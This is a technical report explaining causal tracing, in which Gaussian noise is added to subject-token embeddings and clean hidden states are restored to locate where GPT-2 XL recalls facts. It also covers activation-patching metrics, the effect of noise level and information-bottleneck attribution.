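# Corrupting token embeddings with Gaussian noise to trace information through transformers

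## How damaging an input shows where a model uses it

Causal tracing locates where inside a language model a chosen part of the input contributes to the answer. Researchers add random numbers to the vectors that represent certain input words, which usually spoils the answer. They then restore single internal values from an undamaged run to see which ones repair the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to study how models recall facts. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which overwrites an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run.

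Changing one of a model's internal vectors and watching the answer gives evidence about whether the model uses the information in that vector. Training a small classifier to recover, say, the name of a city from the vector would be easier. But *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a vector may hold that information by coincidence while the model makes no use of it.

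### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" is "Seattle". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. The model stores a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and adds to it a second vector that encodes the token's position.

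These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Meng and colleagues mainly studied. At each position, every layer adds two contributions to a running vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which uses only the vectors at position $i$ and earlier positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of attention across those positions. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes each position's vector separately. The model computes its prediction from the final layer's hidden state at the last position, which is "downtown" in this example.

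So the model can output "Seattle" only if attention, in one or more layers, carries information from the positions of "Space" and "Needle" to the position of "downtown". The equation doesn't specify which layers do this or how the MLPs have changed the vector at "Needle" by then. Because each layer adds to the running vector, information can also bypass any single component, which causes problems later in this report.

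### Three runs and two effects

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt and the researcher stores every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and then lets the model compute as usual. The words "is in downtown" are undamaged, so the prompt still needs a location to complete it, but the landmark's name is now hard or impossible to identify. The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one position and one layer with its clean value, then lets the rest of the computation run without further changes.

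A full trace repeats the restored run for every position and layer, so six tokens and 48 layers require 288 restorations per draw of noise. The results are usually shown as a heatmap. Some of its values are known in advance. Restoring the last layer's state at the last position always returns the clean answer, because the model computes the answer from that state alone. Restoring a state at a position before the first noisy token never changes anything, because noise cannot affect earlier positions and the clean and corrupted states there are identical.

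Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ for its probability once the clean hidden state $h$ is back in place. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In an invented example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50. Restoring the hidden state at "Needle" after layer 12 raises the probability to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25, or half the total. Restoring the state at "is" after the same layer raises it only to 0.11, an indirect effect of 0.01. Restoring the state at "downtown" after layer 40 raises it to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.45. The effects at "Needle" and "downtown" sum to 0.70, more than the total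 effect, because both states lie on the same route from subject to answer and restoring either one raises the probability. Indirect effects therefore can't be treated as separate shares of the total.

The standard method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3σ to the embedding of every subject token, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text. Researchers average the results over ten independent draws of noise per prompt, then over many prompts. This gives the average total effect and, for each position and layer, the average indirect effect. In GPT-2 XL, the average indirect effect peaked at the last subject token, in the middle layers.

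### From drug trials to language models

The two effects come from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians and epidemiologists use to separate the routes by which a cause acts. Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), works with the case of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. The total effect of the drug compares patients with and without it. To isolate what passes through the aspirin, Pearl proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment:

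$$\text{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $x^*$ is the reference condition (no drug), $x$ is the other condition (drug), and $Z_x$ is the value of the mediator (aspirin) under $x$. NIE stands for natural indirect effect. It matches the indirect effect in causal tracing term for term if $x^*$ is the noisy prompt, $x$ is the intact prompt, and $Z$ is a hidden state.

Pearl also shows that the direct and indirect effects of a change add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not necessarily in nonlinear systems such as transformers.

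The quantity is hard to measure in patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Pearl spends much of his paper on the assumptions under which data from different people can be used instead. Vig and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise with a network, because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention.

They were also the first to apply the analysis to language models, and they corrupted the input by changing a word. Given "The nurse said that", the model they examined assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the indirect effect, they kept the "nurse" prompt and set a single neuron or attention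 head to the value it takes in the "man" prompt, which put altered values into the original run. Meng and colleagues instead put original values into an altered run, and they corrupted the input with noise rather than a hand-picked word.

Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt. It works on any sentence with a known subject, whereas a word swap requires finding a counterpart. Meng and colleagues named the whole procedure causal tracing. Some later authors use the term for all activation patching, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend dropping it.

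### Noise or another landmark

The main alternative to noise is symmetric token replacement, which follows Vig and colleagues' idea of changing a word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines it as swapping the key tokens for related ones of equal token length. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted input is still an ordinary sentence, but its answer is now "Rome". If restoring a value brings "Paris" back, that value carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

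Adding noise does not produce a second answer of this kind. An embedding with 3σ noise matches no token, and the layers above it may receive vectors unlike any they received in training (off-distribution vectors). Zhang and Nanda suspect that these disturb parts of the model unrelated to the missing information.

Adding noise and swapping tokens also remove different information. A patching experiment can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that handle which politician it is, but misses those that only detect that the subject is a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because they behave alike in both runs. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum likewise keeps a famous European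 landmark in the sentence. Noise can remove both the landmark's identity and the fact that it is a landmark, so a restored state may score well for supplying either one. Whether this is an advantage depends on what one wants to find.

### Measuring the repair

Total and indirect effects need some number to stand for how well the model answers. Three are in common use.

Probability, the choice of Meng and colleagues, is simply the probability of the correct answer. Logit difference uses the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the logits. It is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for example "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale its recovery so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means as good as the clean run:

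$$\frac{LD_{\text{restored}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares whole distributions over the vocabulary. For a run with output distribution $P$ it is

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_w P_{\text{clean}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(w)}{P(w)}$$

which is zero when $P$ equals the clean distribution. The effect of a restoration is the amount by which it lowers this number.

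The choice matters even for a single restored run. Here is the invented example again, with "Paris" as the wrong answer and all remaining words lumped together:

| Run | "Seattle" | "Paris" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Restored ("Needle", layer 12) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Measured by probability, the restoration recovers 0.25 of the 0.50 lost, or 50%. The logit difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is 2.48 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1.48 in the restored run, a recovery of 59%. Restoration lowers the KL divergence from 0.75 to 0.13, which closes 83% of the gap.

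Each measure can mislead. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so the same internal contribution can look negligible or decisive depending on the probability in the corrupted run. Adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% in one case, but from 30% to 76% in another. Probability also can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda observe that if corruption has already pushed it close to zero, a component that works against the right answer can barely lower it further, so its effect is hard to detect.

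Logit difference avoids both problems and ignores components that raise the two answers equally. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it can mislead when the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, because a patch that merely breaks the model will then lower that answer's logit and look like a repair. KL divergence registers every change in the output distribution, including changes irrelevant to the question. Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda. Logit difference is awkward to use with noise, though, because noise does not supply a wrong answer to subtract, so Zhang and Nanda had to take "Rome" from the matching replacement prompt.

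### What restoration misses

Causal tracing puts clean values into a corrupted run. The reverse experiment puts a corrupted value into a run on the intact prompt, as Vig and colleagues did with their altered neurons. Causal tracing tests whether a single clean value is sufficient to restore the answer while the subject stays corrupted. The reverse experiment tests whether that value is necessary to maintain the answer when everything else starts out clean, and neither result implies the other.

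Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a hypothetical circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C feeds the output. In the AND version, C is active only if both A and B are active, while in the OR version either one is enough.

| Intervention | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore clean A, or clean B, in the corrupted run | No change | Answer returns |
| Restore clean C in the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer returns |
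| Insert corrupted A, or corrupted B, in the clean run | Answer lost | No change |
| Insert corrupted C in the clean run | Answer lost | Answer lost |

Restoration misses A and B in the AND circuit because the circuit needs both and the researcher repairs only one at a time. Insertion misses them in the OR circuit, where the one left intact is enough to produce the output.

Their second toy circuit is closer to a transformer. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination. Inserting corrupted values from a prompt of random words shows that both embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Restoring clean values one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A high indirect effect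 therefore shows that enough information passes through a place to produce the answer, but not which steps put the information there. In a causal trace, the effect also depends on the uncorrupted words. The state at "Needle" can restore "Seattle" only because "is in downtown" was never corrupted and still indicates that a place comes next.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalize the example to gates that connect directly to the output. They add a third type, the ADDER, in which contributions sum. Restoration and insertion both recover complete ADDER gates, but only restoration recovers complete OR gates and only insertion recovers complete AND gates. They propose using both methods and comparing the results. In the models they studied, OR gates tended to join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates tended to join paths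 for different functions that were all necessary.

Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the gap between the two directions. It proves that the effect of inserting a corrupted value equals the effect of restoring the clean one plus an interaction term, which measures how much a component's contribution depends on what the rest of the model is doing. If C counts as 1 when active and 0 when inactive, restoring A in the AND circuit has an effect of 0 and corrupting it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is +1. The interaction is −1 in the OR circuit and 0 for an ADDER.

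In GPT-2 small, an attention head that helps the model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary" has a strongly negative interaction. Restoring the head's output raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest such effect of any head, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294. The sign alone doesn't establish that a head acts as a gate, because quite different relations between heads can produce the same sign.

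The interaction term can grow with the distance between clean and corrupted activations. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in such sentences, the two directions gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 small's heads, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With a corrupted prompt that differed more, repeating no name, the correlation fell to 0.509. Both comparisons used pairs of real prompts. Noise at 3σ moves an embedding about twice as far as replacing it with that of a random other token (3σ per component against roughly 1.4σ), so the two directions could well disagree more under noise.

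## How much of a token survives the noise

Noise at 3σ removes less information about the original token than swapping in a random token does, even though it moves the embedding further. The noisy embedding is the original vector plus a disturbance, so it still depends on the original token, while the embedding of a randomly chosen token does not. Meng and colleagues accurately write that the model "loses some information about the subject", and it would be too strong to say that the noise deletes this information.

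If part of "Space Needle" survives in the corrupted run, a restored hidden state may bring back "Seattle" only in combination with that part. The indirect effect is then measured against a baseline that still contains some information about the subject.

### Adding, replacing and mixing

Let $x$ be a clean embedding and $\varepsilon$ a vector of random numbers that does not depend on $x$. Researchers use noise in three ways:

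$$\text{adding: } x+\varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{replacing: } \varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{mixing: } \lambda x+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

Causal tracing adds noise to a token's embedding x, which is closer to mixing the embedding with noise than to replacing it. A mixture has the form λx + (1 − λ)ε, where λ = 1 leaves the embedding intact and λ = 0 replaces it with noise. Suppose the noise ε has the same standard deviation σ as the embeddings. At λ = ¼, the mixture is ¼x + ¾ε, which is exactly a quarter of x + 3ε, the result of adding 3σ noise to the embedding. Both vectors therefore have one part token to three parts noise, and they differ only in length.

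Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, draw the line between these operations formally. Ablation means disabling a component of a model, which may be an attention head, a neuron or a token embedding, to measure how much the model depends on it. Write $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ for the output on input $X$ when the researcher sets component $\mathcal{A}$ to the value $a$. A total ablation uses

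$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, A) \quad\text{with } A \text{ statistically independent of } X$$

In a partial ablation, $A$ can depend on $X$. Setting the component to zero is a total ablation, as is setting it to its average over many inputs, its value on another randomly drawn input, or a learned constant (discussed in a later section). Li and Janson classify adding Gaussian noise as a partial ablation, and by their definition it remains partial at any finite noise level.

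They also class swapping in a matched alternative prompt as partial. Someone who knew that the experimenter always replaces a landmark with another of equal token length could infer from "Colosseum" that the original was a landmark and how many tokens it had. But the experimenter chose which properties the swap preserves and can list them, whereas added noise leaves a faint copy of everything in the embedding, including the identity of the landmark.

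This independence applies only to the corrupted component. A random vector in place of "Needle" contains no information about "Needle", but the model can still predict it from an intact "Space". Researchers therefore corrupt every token of the subject.

### One embedding under 3σ noise

We can calculate whether the faint copy is enough to identify the token. The figures in this subsection and the next are this report's own calculations for an idealised model, not measurements. In this model, each embedding has 1,600 entries, as in GPT-2 XL, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. All entries are independent draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the position vector is left out.

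The clean embedding then has a length of about √1600 σ, or 40σ. The noise has a length of about 120σ and is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the noisy vector has a length of √(40² + 120²) σ ≈ 126.5σ. The cosine between the clean and noisy vectors is 40/126.5, or about 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The cosine between the noisy vector and the original embedding is 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees. That is close enough to identify the token by searching the embedding table for the closest direction, because unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine between the noisy vector and the embedding of some other token is around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√1600 = 0.025. Even the best match among the 50,256 wrong tokens typically reaches only about 0.11.

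Comparing two candidate tokens leads to the same conclusion. Their embeddings lie about √3200 σ ≈ 56.6σ apart, so an ideal decoder would choose the wrong one only if the noise moved the vector more than 28.3σ toward it, past the midpoint. The noise has a standard deviation of 3σ in every direction, so this would take a shift of about 9.4 standard deviations. The chance that the decoder picks any of the 50,256 wrong tokens is far below one in a trillion.

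Information theory puts a ceiling on what could pass through the noise. The capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise, for $d$ entries with signal variance $\sigma^2$ and noise variance $(3\sigma)^2$, is

$$C=\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{(3\sigma)^2}\right)=800\,\log_2\frac{10}{9}\approx 122\ \text{bits}$$

Identifying one token out of 50,257 takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. The capacity would fall that low only if the noise rose to about 8.6σ.

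Real embeddings are harder to decode. They share a mean, which raises σ when σ is measured over all entries but doesn't help tell tokens apart. If half of the variance came from the shared mean, the capacity would drop to about 62 bits and the margin would fall from 9.4 to 6.7 standard deviations. Uneven variance across directions lowers the capacity further.

Related tokens also lie close together. Two embeddings with a cosine of 0.9 have a margin of only about 3 standard deviations, so the decoder would confuse them about once in 700 draws. As noise increases, it obscures the differences between similar tokens before it obscures the general kind of token. Noise at 3σ doesn't come close to erasing the token, unless real embeddings are far more crowded than these examples assume.

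### Why the model may still lose it

An ideal decoder compares the noisy vector with every clean embedding, using all 1,600 entries at once, but a trained network has no component built to do this.

The noisy vector first goes through layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. GPT-2 normalises the input of every attention layer and MLP but leaves the running vector itself unchanged. The noisy vector's entries have a standard deviation of √10 σ ≈ 3.16σ, so normalisation divides them by a number 3.16 times as large as it would without noise. The attention layer or MLP therefore receives a vector of the usual size in which the token's part is only 32% as large as normal.

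Normalisation discards only the average and the overall length, so the token remains identifiable from the direction. The shrinkage can still cause a component with a fixed threshold to miss the token. For example, a neuron whose weights point exactly along the embedding of "Needle" might give a response of 40 to the clean "Needle" after normalisation, and responses around 0 to other tokens, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 20 separates them. The noisy "Needle" gives about 12.6, far above any other token but below the threshold, so the neuron does not activate. A threshold of 6 would have detected it, but training on intact text would not favour 6 over 20 because both work on clean tokens.

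Each attention head in GPT-2 XL compresses the vector to 64 numbers before passing anything on. Under the same assumptions, 64 noisy dimensions can carry at most 4.9 bits, which is too few to identify a token. A real head may carry more if it reads the directions in which embeddings vary most, and many heads run in parallel.

The running vector also stays about three times as long as usual. The early layers work from normalised inputs, so they add contributions of roughly the usual size. These change the vector's direction less than they would in a clean run, and the noise stays dominant for longer.

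The output of a corrupted run gives some idea of what the model recovers. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a notebook that reimplements the method, adds noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" in GPT-2 XL ("Needle" is two tokens). The probability of "Seattle" drops from 97.6% to 2.6%, but it is still the third most likely continuation, behind "Los" and "San" and just ahead of "Toronto", "Chicago" and "Houston". A reader who saw only "is in downtown" might guess much the same continuations, so Seattle's rank is weak evidence that any information about the Space Needle survived the noise.

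In *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adding noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" lowers the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. The intact word "tower" may account for part of the remaining probability. To test whether the model is using information that survived the noise or just guessing from the rest of the prompt, one could run the same prompt with independent random vectors in place of the noised embeddings. If "Paris" were more probable with the noised embeddings than with the random vectors, that would suggest the model had used the surviving information, although the two kinds of vector might also disturb the model to different degrees.

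### The level and shape of the noise

The literature's notation for the noise level is ambiguous. Meng and colleagues draw the noise from $\mathcal{N}(0;\nu)$ and set ν to three times the standard deviation of token embeddings. The second number in this notation is usually a variance, which would make the standard deviation of the noise √ν.

Arora's reimplementation multiplies standard normal draws by 0.1346, which makes ν a standard deviation and puts σ at about 0.045. If 0.1346 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.367, or about 8.2σ rather than 3σ, close to the level at which even an ideal decoder begins to lose the token. A reimplementation is indirect evidence about the original experiments, but Arora also describes the constant as a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, which matches the verbal description by Meng and colleagues.

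The multiple of σ matters more than the absolute noise level, because embedding scale differs between models. Meng and colleagues set ν to 0.025 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion), both about a fifth of the value for GPT-2 XL.

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of noise. Reducing the standard deviation from 3σ to σ made the average total effect, which is the gap between clean and corrupted runs, too small to leave much room for measuring indirect effects. Noise drawn uniformly between −3σ and 3σ produced effects large enough for tracing but smaller than those of the 3σ Gaussian.

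The uniform test changes the level as well as the shape, since a uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of only 1.73σ. The idealised model from above gives these values for the levels in question:

| Noise | Standard deviation | Cosine with clean embedding | Capacity (bits) | Margin between two tokens (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, reduced | σ | 0.71 | 800 | 28.3 |
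| Uniform, ±3σ | 1.73σ | 0.50 | about 332 | 16.3 |
| Gaussian, standard | 3σ | 0.32 | 122 | 9.4 |
| Gaussian, if ν were a variance | 8.2σ | 0.12 | 17 | 3.5 |

The damage to the answer grows from the first row to the third, although an ideal decoder could identify the token without error in all three. The model gets worse at using the noisy vector, so the total effect can't measure how much information the noise removed.

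Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the technique is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that the model can still recover the correct completion at a level only slightly below the usual one. Meng and colleagues' test supports the direction of this claim, but it jumps from 3σ to σ, so it doesn't establish how sharp the transition is.

The remaining test used noise drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings. This also produced total effects strong enough for tracing, though again smaller than with 3σ. The result is surprising because noise at σ failed despite having about the same overall spread. The covariance-matched noise may work better because it is concentrated in the directions in which tokens differ, which are presumably the ones the model uses. Its mean also shifts every embedding the same way.

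The description is also consistent with the Gaussian sample replacing the embedding instead of being added to it. This would be a total ablation, leaving a vector of roughly normal size that contains nothing of the original token embedding.

### Fitting the noise to measure information

Causal tracing applies one noise level to every subject token. Other researchers let an optimiser choose the noise and treat the result as a measure of how much information a prediction requires.

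Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed information bottleneck attribution for image classifiers. They take a trained network, leave its weights alone, and mix noise into the output $R$ of an intermediate layer:

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_R,\sigma_R^2)$$

Each entry has its own λ, and the noise has the mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ that the entry normally shows across inputs. Schulz and colleagues damp the signal as they increase the noise because the later layers were trained on inputs of a certain variance. Adding noise at full signal strength would exceed that variance, as adding 3σ noise to an embedding does. At λ = 0, the network receives a value of ordinary size that contains no information from the original entry. For λ between 0 and 1, the variance matches the normal one only approximately.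 At a fixed λ of ½, for example, it is half the normal variance.

For a given image, the method looks for the noisiest mixture that still yields the right class. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_I$ measures the information that passes, and β sets the price of that information. The search starts with λ at about 0.993, so that almost everything passes, and then takes ten optimisation steps with ten noisy copies of the image. If β is too high, the optimiser discards everything and the correct class falls to a probability of zero.

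The exact quantity of interest is the mutual information between $R$ and $Z$, meaning how much the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other. It requires the overall distribution of $Z$, which nobody can calculate for a real network. Schulz and colleagues substitute a Gaussian $Q$ with independent entries and the normal mean and variance, and use

$$\mathcal{L}_I=\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}(P(Z|R)\,\|\,Q(Z))\big]=I[R,Z]+D_{KL}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z))$$

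A KL divergence is never negative, so this is an upper bound on the information. For one entry that lies $z$ standard deviations from its mean, the divergence between the two Gaussians works out in bits as

$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-\lambda}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2z^2-1}{2\ln 2}$$

The bound is zero at λ = 0, whatever the value of $z$, and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. For the idealised embedding at λ = ¼, the mixture equivalent to 3σ noise, the bound averages 0.145 bits per entry, or 231 bits over 1,600 entries. This is nearly twice the exact figure of 122 bits, the capacity calculated earlier.

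The method's main guarantee holds even when the bound overestimates the information. If the bound is zero for a region of the image, the true information is zero too, and the network has reached its answer without that region. In one example from Schulz and colleagues, the faces of monkeys score up to 3 bits per pixel while a tree scores close to zero. They add that the network might still use a region that scores zero when no noise is present. This could happen when either of two regions is enough for the answer, like the inputs of an OR gate, because one of them could then score zero.

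### The same bottleneck in BERT

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the same formula and bound to BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each position. They fit a mixture after one layer and scored each token by the total bits at its position. To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens from the text and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original, noise-free model, with a larger fall indicating a better choice of tokens.

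The baselines are random scores and two established methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME fits a simple, interpretable model to BERT's behaviour around one input, while integrated gradients accumulates the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input. The tasks are classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, in two versions, and RTE), and identifying the topic of news items (AG News).

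| Task | Information bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |

The bottleneck performs best on IMDB and MNLI by a clear margin and on RTE by a narrow one, but the other two methods both beat it on AG News. The test also checks only the ranking of tokens, so it provides no evidence that a token with a score of 4 bits supplies twice as much information as one with a score of 2.

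The scores depend on the layer. On IMDB, Jiang and colleagues got the most useful scores after layers 1, 8 and 9, and they used layer 9 for the comparison above. After layer 1 the vectors at different positions are still distinct, but by layer 9 the vector at one position may hold information from many others. The bits measured at the position of "liked" in a late layer may therefore be about other words. A hidden state in a causal trace may likewise hold information from other positions.

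### How much noise a word tolerates

*Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is closer to causal tracing in that it adds Gaussian noise to word embeddings without damping them. It measures how much noise it can add to each word before a chosen hidden state changes. If the state barely changes under heavy noise, it has lost most of the information in the word's embedding.

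Let $s=\Phi(x)$ be the hidden state for the clean sentence, and let word $i$ receive noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in each of its $K$ entries. Guan and colleagues choose all the $\sigma_i$ together to minimise

$$\sum_i(-\log\sigma_i)+\frac{1}{K\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\Phi(x+\varepsilon)-s\|^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right]$$

The first term rewards noise and the second penalises change in the hidden state, relative to its normal variance $\sigma_S^2$. The constant τ sets their relative weight. When the noise is small enough that the network responds linearly, the optimal $\sigma_i$ is inversely proportional to the size of the hidden state's gradient with respect to word $i$. The method can differ from a gradient only when the noise is large enough to make the response nonlinear.

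They turn the fitted noise into an amount of discarded information through the entropy of a Gaussian:

$$H(\tilde{X}_i\,|\,s)=\frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e)+K\log\sigma_i$$

This calculation treats every point around the embedding as a possible input. In a model with 768-dimensional embeddings, doubling $\sigma_i$ adds 768 bits to the entropy, whereas identifying one of 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16. The values are useful for comparing words, layers or models, but they don't measure a word's identity in bits. They also rest on the assumption that the words in a sentence are independent.

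To check the method against a known answer, Guan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with an attention mechanism to reverse sequences of the letters a, b, c and d. It reached 81% accuracy. At each output step, the fitted noise was low for the letters the network had just received and for the matching stretch of the input, including the letter due next, as reversal requires. A gradient method and an earlier perturbation method showed the same pattern less clearly, and a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network didn't show it.

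The fitted distribution can also separate information about a word from information about its category. For a word such as "tragic", Guan and colleagues calculate how much more probable the hidden state makes that word than random words, then do the same for all words in a category such as emotional adjectives. The difference between the two values measures what the state retains about "tragic" beyond its category, which causal tracing does not isolate.

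## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In the experiment that introduced causal tracing, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from Meng and colleagues, these are "Edmund Neupert", "plays the instrument" and "piano". The prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object.

### Choosing facts that the model knows

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues compiled for the same project. They gave GPT-2 XL the subject and a template for the relation, then had it continue the text, always taking the most probable next token. They kept a fact if the continuation contained the correct object before any other capitalised word. The text up to the object, including any words the model had added, became the prompt. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

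For these prompts, "known" means only that GPT-2 XL ranked the correct answer first. The model gave that answer an average probability of 27.0%, so its confidence was often low.

Words the model adds can also spoil a prompt. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly by this criterion. Eight contain the word "not", as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" counts as correct. Others give the answer away, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice", which anyone can complete with "hockey" without having heard of the player.

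### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues added noise to every subject token, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one hidden state at a time and found two places where doing so raised this probability.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" found two sites in GPT-2 XL where hidden states had a strong causal effect on factual predictions. One is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which the paper calls unsurprising because the prediction is read from there. The other is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the first position at which the model has access to the whole name. The average indirect effect at this token peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, counting layers from 0.

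The appendix gives a different figure for the same peak. There, restoring a single state at around layer 15 raises the average probability to 15.0%, about 6.5 points above the corrupted run. That is 35% of the total effect, compared with 47% by the first figure.

Both figures are averages at a fixed layer, but the best layer varies from prompt to prompt. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability reached 19.5%. Selecting the maximum partly explains this figure, because the highest of 48 noisy measurements tends to be too high. It is still well below 27.0%, so restoring one clean vector at the end of the name usually doesn't fully undo the effect of the noise.

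### Why they restored ten layers at a time

A hidden state is the sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output up to that layer, so restoring it doesn't show which of these terms supplied the useful part. Meng and colleagues first restored a single clean MLP or attention output at a time. This generally had a negligible effect, and they concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten consecutive outputs of one type at one position, from four layers below a central layer to five layers above it.

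| Restored values | Position and layer of the peak | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 (about 6.5 from the appendix) |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 (from the appendix) |

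MLPs account for most of the effect at the last subject token, and attention matters more at the last token of the prompt. This fits the idea that MLPs process the subject at its own position and attention later moves the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

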